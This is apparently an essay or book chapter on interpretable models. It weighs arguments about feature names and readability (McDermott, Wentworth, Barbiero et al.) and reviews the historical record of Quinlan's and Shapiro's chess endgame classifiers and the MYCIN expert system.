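If readers depend so heavily on the names of features, those names need to be justified. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this problem in 1976 with the term "wishful mnemonics", where a mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what part of a program is for. In a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott complains that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what needs to be proved. He says the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a commentary that shares the title of McDermott's paper, Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott spends three pages on the label "is a", which programs used for links such as the one between "canary" and "bird".

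The AI safety researcher John Wentworth applied a similar argument to readable models in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram that looks easy to understand: the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe a model in which the season affects room temperature and exercise, these affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's work. The calculations do not use the words, so replacing them with random strings would not change what the model does.

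The clinic's three rules can be put to the same test. Let G1 stand for fever, G2 for crackles and G3 for low oxygen:

- if G1 and G2, then G4
- if G4, then G5
- if G4 and G3, then G6

Given G1 and G2, the inference engine adds G4 and then G5, as it did when G4 was "lung infection suspected" and G5 was "order an X-ray". A factory could use the same rules for a machine that runs hot and vibrates. In the points table, low oxygen and crackles score 2 points each, so someone who sees only the renamed version can't tell which row is which, or that either row concerns a patient. The reader can still see from the rules that G4 requires both G1 and G2, and from the table that one row counts half as much as each of the other two.

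Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world. Researchers who study neural networks try to do this when they look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. In his view, a node labelled "tree" poses the same problem, because the label doesn't make it any easier to check that the node really represents trees. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their parts have no labels to mislead people into thinking they know what the parts mean.

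Wentworth's argument goes too far for the clinic's features. The doctors defined fever as a temperature of 38 °C or more, and anyone with a thermometer can check an entry against that definition. So φ links the feature to the world, even though the rules don't. The argument is stronger for "lung infection suspected", which nobody measures. If the clinic renamed that node "patient is contagious", the X-ray orders would stay the same. It is also stronger when a neural network fills in "crackles" from a sound recording, since the network may be responding to something other than crackles.

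A commenter on the post who works on probabilistic programming, in which the model is itself a program that makes uncertain predictions, replied that names are only one source of meaning. Modellers can also build meaning into the structure. One of the commenter's examples is a system that describes a series of measurements over time by combining mathematical building blocks. From the result, a person can tell whether the series probably repeats, has a steady trend or changes abruptly at some point. A standard building block for repetition is

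k(t, t′) = exp(−2 sin²(π|t − t′| / p) / ℓ²)

which gives the correlation between the values at times t and t′. The constant p is the length of one cycle, and ℓ controls how smoothly the series varies. When the two times are exactly p apart, the sine is zero and the correlation is 1. When they are half a cycle apart and ℓ = 1, it is only 0.14. Renaming k, p and ℓ changes none of this, so a mathematician could still work out that the series repeats. But the formula can't reveal whether the series records airline passengers or cases of flu.

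Another commenter under Wentworth's post objected that its title ignores model size. A probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice.

One side of the thread argued that people could never write by hand a symbolic model large enough to solve the problems deep learning solves, so a program would have to generate the model's structure from data, and nobody would have named the nodes. A commenter on the other side thought that mistakes in names chosen by a person are easier to correct than labels from an opaque process. In another exchange, a commenter agreed that learned probabilistic models differ from neural networks mostly in degree, and wasn't sure the difference would be large.

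Models built on expert-defined features avoid part of this problem, because their features have names before any training takes place.

### Whether readable pieces add up

Wentworth also argues that even if every name were accurate, a person could understand every piece of a system and every connection between the pieces without understanding the whole. For example, he understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, but he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. He argues that the problem gets worse as the number of pieces grows.

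Even the clinic's three rules show the effect on a small scale. Suppose that a doctor closes the gap for patients with low oxygen alone by adding a fourth rule: if oxygen is low, suspect a lung infection. The new rule is easy to read and has the intended result, because the second rule now orders an X-ray. But the third rule admits anyone who has both a suspected infection and low oxygen, so the clinic now admits every patient with low oxygen. Previously, only patients with all three signs were admitted by the rules. A doctor can spot this among four rules. Among 500 rules there are 124,750 pairs that might interact. (William Clancey found a further gap in MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, whose readable rules often omitted the reasons behind them.)

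How much the parts interact depends on the reasoning layer. In a points table, a new row adds its own points without changing the effect of any other row, unless someone refits the table.

Vendrov, replying to Wentworth, accepts that readable pieces don't automatically make a readable whole, but argues that people can choose to combine them in ways that do, as engineers routinely do. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, contains millions of lines of code, too many for one person to know in full, yet programmers can find the part they need and change it. Vendrov concludes that the problem needs a large, well-coordinated engineering project more than new research. Another participant doubts that people understand such systems so well, arguing that they have a general idea of how the parts work together, but not one detailed enough to give solid guarantees.

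The kernel is good evidence that people can design large readable systems. Its programmers chose where one part ends and the next begins, and they could reject code that ignored those boundaries. A training algorithm that optimizes only for accurate predictions does not enforce such boundaries, so the kernel is much weaker evidence that large models assembled by a machine can be readable.

### Transparent models that people cannot comprehend

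Sokol and Vogt turn from the model to its reader. They argue that transparency, meaning that a person can inspect the features and the calculation, is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. They build on an earlier definition by Sokol and Peter Flach:

explainability = reasoning(transparency | context)

To understand a transparent model, a reader has to reason about what it shows, and the result depends on context, including the reader's knowledge and purpose. A model may be clear to the engineer who built it but mean nothing to the patient it concerns. Some readers also draw the wrong conclusions. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people who looked at a decision tree tended to assume that the feature in its first question was the most important, which is not always true.

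Their main example is a very large decision tree. It is transparent but, like Lipton's tree with 1,024 leaves, too big to take in as a whole, partly because people can hold only about seven items in working memory. Practice helps by letting them group familiar items into larger units. A builder can also restore some understanding by using a program to extract a short explanation from the tree.

In the clinic's tree, the patient with normal oxygen, crackles and a fever has a risk of 30%, and the neighbouring leaf, for patients without fever, has a risk of 8%. A program that compares the two leaves can report that the patient would not have had an X-ray without the fever. The program produces this explanation after the decision, but takes it directly from the tree and uses the same features. Rudin's objection that a simplified stand-in must differ from the original somewhere doesn't apply,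 because the explanation uses the original tree. The explanation is true, but it covers only this patient and a single change.

The large tree shows that people may not understand a model even when it is transparent. It is harder to show that they can understand only transparent models, because people learn to predict many things they can't look inside, and one recent definition of interpretability counts that ability as understanding.

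### Understanding as agreement

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a model as interpretable to a user if the two reach the same results from the same inputs. Write m for the model, h for the user's own way of reasoning, and τ for a translation from the model's variables into the user's words. The condition is

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

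On the left, the model computes an answer and somebody translates it. On the right, somebody translates the input and the user works out the answer. In their example, the model receives two numbers describing a coloured digit, either 0 or 1. The numbers mean "is a one" and "is red", and the output means "is even". For the input (0, 0), the model returns 1, which translates to "even". A user who is told "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even, so the model and the user agree on this input. If they agree on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

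To be certain of full agreement, a user would have to check every possible input. With D yes/no inputs, the table has 2ᴰ rows. The clinic's three features give 8 rows, which a doctor can check in a few minutes. A picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is far fewer than the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is more. Exceeding that estimate would take a picture of about 17 by 17 pixels. They are still right that the 10 by 10 picture has too many rows to check, since a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years.

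They prove that a shorter check is possible only if there is a sufficient feature set with only K features, which shrinks the table from 2ᴰ rows to 2ᴷ. The translation must also be sound, meaning that a translated word applies to the same objects as the original. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not.

This requirement turns the argument from names into a practical test. One can check whether a model's "crackles" is correctly named by seeing whether the model and a doctor apply the word to the same people in a sample of patients. The sample can reveal a wrong translation, but it can't prove that the translation holds for every future patient.

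Even the smaller table doubles in length with each added feature. If all 400 features of the child-welfare model were yes/no questions, the table would have about 10¹²⁰ rows. A user who knows that the model is a weighted sum doesn't need the table, because 400 weights and a constant determine every row. The form of the reasoning layer therefore matters a great deal, even though the definition is based only on comparing answers.

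The definition also leaves open what h should be. Suppose a doctor would X-ray any patient who has low oxygen, or who has both fever and crackles. She agrees with the clinic's points table on seven of the eight possible patients and disagrees about the one whose only sign is low oxygen. If h is her own medical judgement, the table is only partly interpretable to her, even though she knows exactly why it sends that patient home (low oxygen scores 2 points, and an X-ray requires 3). If h is her prediction of the table's output, she is right all eight times, and the definition comes close to Lipton's idea of a simulatable model. The second reading fits the purpose better, because a doctor who wants to correct a model has to understand it in the cases where she disagrees with it. Under the first reading, even a black box would pass the test if its outputs happened to match all her judgements.

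### World models that people could audit

These arguments matter beyond points tables because some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by storing its knowledge in a form people can read. The AI would predict the effects of actions using a world model, which is a representation of how things work. If the world model were a symbolic program instead of neural network weights, people could inspect it before relying on its predictions.

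The commenter who defended built-in structure was hopeful about this approach and pointed to large symbolic models that already exist. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics. These models may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people designed them and can improve them. The commenter added that programs that write such models automatically were still at an early stage. Language models might be able to supply the names, since researchers had begun using them to restore readable names in deliberately obscured computer code.

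A sceptic in the same discussion agreed that a program for generating handwritten characters can have a readable structure, but doubted that the much larger world model of a general AI could have one too. That model would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when to try a particular inequality in a mathematical proof, and it might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting program. The sceptic also wondered how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions that a leading physicist uses to think about mathematics.

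Gambhir and colleagues regard a detailed simulation of the universe based on Newtonian gravity as fully explainable, because physicists know the law behind every step. They add that physicists often still need separate, simpler models to explain large-scale results such as the shapes of galaxies. Someone who audited a symbolic world model could similarly be able to read every rule but not foresee the rules' combined implications, which matter most for safety.

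Vendrov thinks that people could build a powerful system from readable parts. He sees the main obstacle as the possibility that an equally powerful system that nobody can read might be much easier to build. Developers have so far built the unreadable kind. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and a readable model of the whole world remains a proposal. Gambhir and colleagues class common language models as neither interpretable nor explainable, because users have no access to their internals.

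## The record of building chess endgame classifiers

In most fields, it is hard to test whether experts can put enough features into words, because people know the correct answer only for past cases. Chess endgames with three or four pieces are an exception, because a builder can check a classifier against a complete list of positions and results. Around 1980, Ross Quinlan did this for king and rook against king and knight, and Alen Shapiro did it for king and pawn against king and rook. Their programs only classified positions, for example as won or not won for White, and did not play chess.

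*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) describes how a program gets the complete list of results by working backwards from the end of the game. The program first marks the positions that White has plainly won, such as those with a new queen that Black can't capture. It then marks every position from which White can move to a marked one. It marks a position with Black to move only if all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions. The program repeats these steps until it finds no new wins. Searching forwards would be hopeless because wins can take up to 38 ply (moves by one player). With eight possible moves at each ply, the search from a single position would cover about 2 × 10³⁴ positions.

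### How ID3 grows a tree

Both men used ID3, Quinlan's program for growing a decision tree from examples. Its main task is to choose which question comes first.

Take a board with only two kings and a white rook, and ask whether the black king can capture the rook on its next move. Two yes/no features are enough: whether the black king stands next to the rook, and whether the white king does too and so guards it. Suppose there are 16 example positions (the numbers are invented):

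| Black king next to rook | White king next to rook | Capture possible | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | no | 6 |

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, measures the uncertainty in a group of p positive and n negative examples in bits:

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) · log₂(n/(p+n))

A group with only one kind of example has an uncertainty of 0, and an even mixture has 1 bit. If a feature A divides the examples into groups with pᵢ positive and nᵢ negative members, its information gain is the drop in average uncertainty:

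gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σᵢ ((pᵢ + nᵢ)/(p + n)) · I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

The 16 positions contain 4 captures, so the initial uncertainty is I(4, 12) = 0.811 bits. Asking about the black king splits them into a group of 10 with no captures and a group of 6 with 4 captures. The average uncertainty falls to (6/16) × 0.918 = 0.344 bits, a gain of 0.467 bits. Asking about the white king first would gain only 0.204 bits, so ID3 puts the black king at the top of the tree. The group of 10 becomes a leaf. ID3 repeats the procedure on the other 6, where asking about the white king removes the remaining uncertainty. The finished tree has two questions and three leaves.

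If the builder had thought of only the first feature, that feature would have been inadequate in Quinlan's sense. ID3 couldn't have separated those 6 positions and would have marked a clash at that point in the tree.

For large collections, ID3 grows a tree from a random sample, tests it on all the other examples, adds some of those it misclassified to the sample, and grows a new tree. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for collections of up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 features. Since ID3 chooses one question at a time, it can miss a smaller tree. Its choices may also differ from an expert's. In one medical task it chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over features that specialists considered more relevant. Information gain favours features with many values, because splitting a value in two can raise the gain but never lower it.

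### Quinlan's features for king and rook against king and knight

Quinlan first wanted to recognise positions that are "lost in 2-ply", meaning that the side with the knight loses within two ply whatever it does. His first 25 features left eleven sets of clashing positions, and ID3 grew a tree of 334 nodes. He then redesigned the features and ended up with 23, which left no clashes and gave a tree of only 83 nodes that was correct for every position.

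A smaller set of features gave an exact answer and a tree a quarter of the size. The better features replaced some of the long chains of questions in the first tree. The clashes would also have helped with the redesign, since each gives the builder specific positions to compare, which is much more useful than knowing only that a model is 97% accurate.

For "lost in 3-ply", Quinlan spent about two man-months finding 49 features, and the resulting tree had 177 nodes. Both numbers were roughly double those for "lost in 2-ply". Almost all the labour went into φ, the step from board to features, and growing the tree was routine once the features were adequate.

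Quinlan's 1986 article describes a chess task with 49 yes/no features, evidently the same one. The features reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 distinct combinations of values. Trees that ID3 built from a fifth of these combinations classified just over 84% of the rest correctly, compared with about 65% for always choosing the more common answer. Adequate features guarantee that an exact tree exists, but ID3 found it only because it had the complete list of combinations.

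The 3-ply tree was exact even though some of the features might have contained programming errors. ID3 builds a tree from the values that the feature programs compute and the correct results from the complete list, without using the features' names or intended definitions. A correct tree exists as long as any two positions with different results differ in at least one feature value, whatever the values mean.

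Suppose a bug reverses the feature "white king next to rook" in the small example. ID3 would swap the two leaves below that question, and the tree would still be right for all 16 positions. Quinlan notes in a footnote that a yes/no feature that is always wrong is only inverted and loses no information. A bug that affects only some positions is more dangerous, because it may give the feature the same value in positions with different results. But this produces a clash, unless other features happen to distinguish those positions.

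Testing every position checks the feature programs and the tree together, so it can't show whether a feature matches its name. Anyone who read the tree with the reversed feature would learn that a king can capture a rook only when the other king guards it, which is the opposite of the rule. Someone who looked at the board, answered the tree's questions correctly and followed the branches would get the wrong result, while the computer would get the right one. Wentworth's complaint about labels thus applies even here, where a person wrote every definition.

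### Shapiro's nine small trees

Exact trees could also be unreadable because, according to Quinlan, experts often found little that was familiar in a tree for their own field. Shapiro therefore wanted rules to be "brain-compatible" as well as accurate, meaning that a person could understand a rule and check it by applying it mentally to any given case. Being able to apply a rule mentally is close to Lipton's idea of a simulatable model. Understanding the rule requires more, because someone can follow a list of questions without seeing why the answers determine the classification.

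In Shapiro's method, structured induction, people split the problem into subproblems, and split those again, until a programmer can code every remaining question directly. ID3 then grows a small tree for each subproblem, starting with the lowest, and each finished tree serves as a single feature one level higher. The expert supplies example positions, preferably ones he expects the current tree to get wrong. Shapiro chose this division of labour because he thought experts usually can't describe their own reasoning but are good at choosing instructive examples for an apprentice.

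In his main experiment, White has a king and a pawn on the square a7, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. There are 209,718 legal positions of this kind. None of the chess books that Shapiro consulted covered them. The pawn needs one more step to become a queen, so White fails to win only if Black can delay or punish that step. The builders turned this idea into 36 features and nine trees on four levels, with no more than seven questions in any tree. This is the top one:

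| Question, in order | Result if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the rook safely? | won | 21,391 |
| Can Black delay the promotion and profit from it? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? | not won | 101 |
| (no to all five) | won | 108,434 |

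In a skewer, the rook attacks the king and captures the piece behind it once the king moves. The questions about delay and skewers lead to further trees, while the programmer coded the other three directly.

One of Shapiro's examples has the white king on g8, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. White can't capture the rook, so the program moves to the second question, which is about delay. The tree for delays rules out a threat of checkmate, a white king on a8 and a white king in check, and then reaches the question about double attacks. If White makes a queen on a8, the rook moves to d8 and attacks both the king and the queen. If the queen takes the rook, the black king takes the queen. If the white king moves away instead, the rook takes the queen. The tree for double attacks checks, among other things, that the black king guards d8 and doesn't block the rook. The answer is "yes",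 so the answer to the question about delay is also "yes", and the position is not won. The program can print each question and its answer in English, so a person can find exactly where they disagree.

For comparison, Shapiro had ID3 grow 50 single trees from the same 36 features. All of them were completely correct.

| | Nine small trees | Single trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 108 in total, at most 15 in one tree | 95.6 on average |
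| Examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Running cost per position (kilobyte-seconds) | 0.135 | 0.114 |

The nine trees together are slightly larger than an average single tree, so any gain in readability comes from how people divided the problem. When ID3 received the 61 examples without this division, 66 single trees classified only 72.1% of positions correctly on average, compared with 61.9% for always answering "won". Shapiro estimates that the division supplied 84% of the information in the finished classifier, but adds that part of the advantage of dividing the problem may come from ID3 coping better with a few features at a time.

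In this ending, the readable small trees needed modestly more resources to run than the single trees, whose memory use multiplied by running time was 15.5% lower on average. But in an earlier experiment with king and pawn against king, the small trees needed fewer resources than the average single tree.

### Errors that the experts did not find

Shapiro built the first version with two students in Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers. None of the three was a strong player, and they learned the ending as they went. They corrected the trees until they could find no more mistakes, which took four man-weeks. Danny Kopec, a national master, then tried to break the classifier with 263 positions (39 of them duplicates) and exposed 23 bugs. That stage took another six man-weeks. Shapiro saved each version and counted its errors once the complete list of results existed.

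| Version | Examples so far | Positions wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 101 | 1,918 | 99.085% |
| First round with Kopec | 181 | 227 | 99.892% |
| Second round | 261 | 69 | 99.967% |
| Third round | 364 | 15 | 99.993% |

This is strong evidence that people can supply a nearly sufficient feature set for a problem that nobody had written down before. But in the first row, the builders were satisfied while 1,918 positions were still wrong. Even after Kopec tried to break the trees, 15 errors remained unnoticed. When the list revealed them, the builders corrected all 15 in under two hours, using the printed questions and answers. The errors were far harder to find than to fix, and in a field without a complete list, some would probably have remained.

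A comparison with the expert-built trees showed that the list had initially misclassified a position as won. White can take the rook with the pawn and promote, but promoting to a queen or rook stalemates Black, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win.

Other builders didn't always do as well. Robert Reinke, a student whom Shapiro had taught the method, worked on the same ending with the pawn on b7 and classified 94.8% of its 206,424 legal positions correctly, leaving more than 10,000 errors. All these figures give every legal position the same weight, including many that would hardly ever occur in a game.

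A correct answer could also have the wrong explanation. The builders had supplied a feature for checkmate, but ID3 chooses features that separate the examples, and it left this one out because others already gave the right result. In two example positions where White was checkmated, the trees correctly classified the position as "not won" but gave delays in promoting the pawn as the reason. Shapiro thought experts should be able to add requirements, such as that the tree must include the checkmate feature.

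### Features patched until they were opaque

The earlier experiment, with king and pawn against king, had a complete list of its 83,622 positions from the start. ID3 took its answers directly from the list, and whenever a clash appeared, the builders could revise a feature until the clash was gone. For pawns on the edge of the board, this took eight rounds, and the number of features grew from four to ten. In the two hardest subproblems, removing one clash often created others, because the new definition fit the position being corrected but not positions elsewhere on the board.

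The resulting trees were all exact and looked as short and orderly as those for the a7 ending. But Shapiro found that the patched features had become "cumbersome and internally opaque". The complexity had moved from the tree into the feature programs, where a reader of the tree wouldn't see it.

He thinks the a7 ending avoided this because its builders had no list to consult. They depended on the experts to explain failures, so each feature had to keep the meaning the experts had given it. The builders also tried to keep each feature program short enough to fit on one screen. When one grew to 55 lines, they turned it into a subproblem with five features of its own, none longer than 21 lines. Shapiro advises responding to a clash by adding a feature or subproblem instead of patching an existing definition.

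A builder can also accept a few errors to get a smaller tree. One tree in the earlier experiment had 17 nodes, and two of its features dealt only with rare special cases. Without those two features, the tree would have had 13 nodes and still been right 99.998% of the time.

The builders had divided the earlier ending into five subproblems, each with a correct and readable tree, but the five answers together didn't always determine the result. In some positions White has two different plans, and Black can stop either one but not both. The tree for each plan correctly classifies it as preventable, yet White wins. The builders had to add a sixth feature for this kind of interference.

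### How far the chess results carry over

The accuracy figures are as reliable as such figures can be, but the evidence on readability is limited. Shapiro graded readability himself, rating single trees grown from the complete list "poor", small trees grown from the list "good", and small trees grown from experts' examples "excellent". He didn't test single trees grown from experts' examples or measure whether readers understood or could apply any of the trees. Kopec compared three ways of wording an explanation and preferred the shortest, but he was one expert judging the output of a classifier he had helped to build. Quinlan later wrote that each of the nine trees "made sense" to an expert, but he described no further test. Gordon and Schoppers, in a project report that Shapiro reprints, preferred the small trees but knew of no evidence that people can't understand more general ones.

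Applying the trees mentally also takes more skill than their length suggests. One question is whether "a skewer threat" is "lurking", and the program that answers it is 31 lines long. A strong player may see the answer at a glance, but a beginner couldn't work it out from the tree. The test for brain compatibility doesn't specify who must be able to apply the tree.

Both endings are also closed domains without noise. To test the effect of noise, Quinlan added it to a chess task with 551 distinct combinations of 39 features. At a noise level of 5%, each affected value had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. The tree got 2.6% of its answers wrong when only the results in the training examples were noisy, and 11.9% wrong when all the features were noisy, both in training and in use.

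Quinlan found that, at higher noise levels, a correct tree grown from clean examples did worse on noisy cases than an imperfect tree grown from examples with the same noise. He concluded that cleaning the features in the training data is counterproductive if the same features will be noisy in use.

Adding pieces makes the experts' task harder too. Shapiro reports that the endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft told him even the greatest experts could not reliably classify positions with king, rook and pawn against king and rook. For that endgame, the builders could still ask an expert for features, but they couldn't rely on the expert for the correct classifications.

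## The record of MYCIN and later expert systems

Builders of chess endgame classifiers could find every mistake by checking against a complete list of results. Medicine has no such list, so the builders of expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, depended on specialists to supply the features and rules and to judge the output. One of the best documented expert systems is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes an early version with 200 rules and 65 clinical parameters, such as the shape of a bacterium or the site of a culture. The physician typed in some of these as features, and the program inferred others using its rules. By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules.

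### How a specialist's knowledge became rules

A knowledge engineer is a programmer who interviews a specialist and turns the answers into rules. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN group's own retrospective, divides the job into three stages. The engineer and the specialist first agree on the problem and a vocabulary for describing it. They then write a first set of rules in that vocabulary. Finally, they run the program on cases, and whenever the specialist objects to a conclusion, they find the rule responsible and change it. First versions were often too general. Specialists found it easier to correct a rule when considering a specific patient than to criticise it in the abstract.

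Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford research, popularized the term "knowledge engineering" in the late 1970s. He argued that a program's performance depends more on the knowledge it contains about its field than on its method of inference. A builder can reuse an inference engine in another field, but the knowledge has to come from people, a few rules at a time. Feigenbaum therefore called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building such systems.

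The MYCIN group tried to widen the bottleneck with editing programs that would let specialists enter rules without an engineer. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes these attempts as largely unsuccessful. The more complex the field, the less time specialists seemed to have for the work. Different specialists also used different concepts, and the group had no tool for reconciling them, so it gave one person the final say over the rules. (Researchers have since tried using language models as a source of rules.)

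Even a willing specialist may not be able to tell the engineer what the engineer needs to know. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) that physicians very often couldn't explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did give reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that he doubted they were describing steps they had consciously taken. He thinks experts leave out the intermediate steps because these rarely differ between patients. Shapiro's structured induction started from a similar observation.

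A specialist can also be wrong about why a correct rule works. For years, medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but low glucose remained a useful sign.

*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), a retrospective, rejects the idea that engineers transfer finished knowledge from experts. The MYCIN group spent much of 1975 to 1977 trying out ways to represent several cultures taken from one patient at different times. No physician had a finished scheme, so the programmers and physicians had to invent one together. On this view, building a rule base is slow partly because it involves new research, and some of the features and concepts in an "expert-defined" vocabulary come from the programmers.

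### MYCIN's rules and its chain of questions

One of MYCIN's rules identifies a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae, which includes *E. coli*:

- if the Gram stain, a dye test, is negative
- and the bacterium is rod-shaped
- and it grows in air
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of the evidence. A value of 1 means a statement is certainly true, −1 means it is certainly false, and 0 means there is no evidence either way or the evidence balances. The specialist who wrote the rule chose this value. The features have certainty factors too, because a physician can type "rod" and add that she is only fairly sure.

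Shortliffe gives an example in which the stain is certainly negative (1.0), the shape is probably a rod (0.8) and growth in air is less certain (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two positive factors by the formula

c = c₁ + c₂ · (1 − c₁)

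The result is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. The order of the two rules makes no difference.

The engine uses backward chaining from a single top rule, which recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it. To test this condition, the engine searches for rules about which organisms require treatment, and one of them depends on whether the organism is causing significant disease. Five rules help determine this. Under one of them, a sample from a normally sterile part of the body is evidence of significance. The engine has no rule for inferring where a sample came from, so it prompts the physician for the site. If an answer makes one condition of a rule false, the engine drops the rule without checking its remaining conditions.

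The physician could reply to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis, in which MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY produced the rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed, and the second produced the rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third showed that corticosteroids would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1). The physician then answered "no", and MYCIN concluded, without asking directly, that the patient had not received corticosteroids.

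Users could ask HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. MYCIN answered both WHY and HOW questions from a list of the rules it had used. Each WHY moved one step closer to the main goal, and each HOW moved one step closer to the facts. These answers can't misstate the calculation in the way Rudin fears, because they consist of the rules that the engine actually applied.

The certainty factors were less clear than they looked. The group had tried to justify them by probability theory. In that interpretation, a positive factor measures how much of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis h the evidence e removes:

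CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that either of two signs alone raises the probability to 55%. By the definition, each sign has a factor of 0.5. MYCIN would combine the two factors into 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 77.5%. If the signs are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it, the correct probability is 93.1%.

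The combining formula can also overstate the evidence. Nine rules with a factor of 0.4 each produce a total of 0.99, even if all nine rely on much the same information. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the theoretical justification was flawed and that specialists had mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated in a single number. A physician who reads "0.8" in a rule can therefore repeat the arithmetic without knowing what the number measures. The exact values mattered little for MYCIN's advice, however, and specialists needed no more than four or five levels of strength.

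### The blinded evaluation

An earlier study had compared MYCIN with specialists, but its judges knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed about the best treatment. In the next study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) concealed the source of each prescription. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. The researchers summarized each case in detail up to the point of treatment and entered only this information into MYCIN.

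Five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same case summaries. They could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

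| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
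| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The hospital's physicians never missed a treatable microbe either, but they used more drugs than MYCIN. They prescribed two or three antimicrobials in eight cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough. MYCIN failed to get approval from a majority of the judges in three cases because it recommended penicillin where at least half of them would have chosen something else or added a second drug.

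The evaluation is good evidence that hand-written rules can perform at a specialist's level on a narrow task. It doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, since the gap was two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. The judges also disagreed so much that even good prescriptions received many poor ratings. Because everybody worked from the same written summaries, the evaluation tested only the reasoning layer, not whether a busy doctor would have noticed and entered the right facts.

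The group had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978. A consultation usually required the physician to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, and that number grew as the group added rules. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. A physician who knew the decisive fact could not enter it until the program reached that question.

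### What students could not learn from the rules

MYCIN's success suggested that its rules would make good teaching material. They were in plain English, and specialists had supplied and approved them. Clancey used about 450 of the rules to build a tutoring program called GUIDON, described in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979). The student played a physician who received a short description of a patient, asked for further facts and proposed diagnoses. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's for the same patient.

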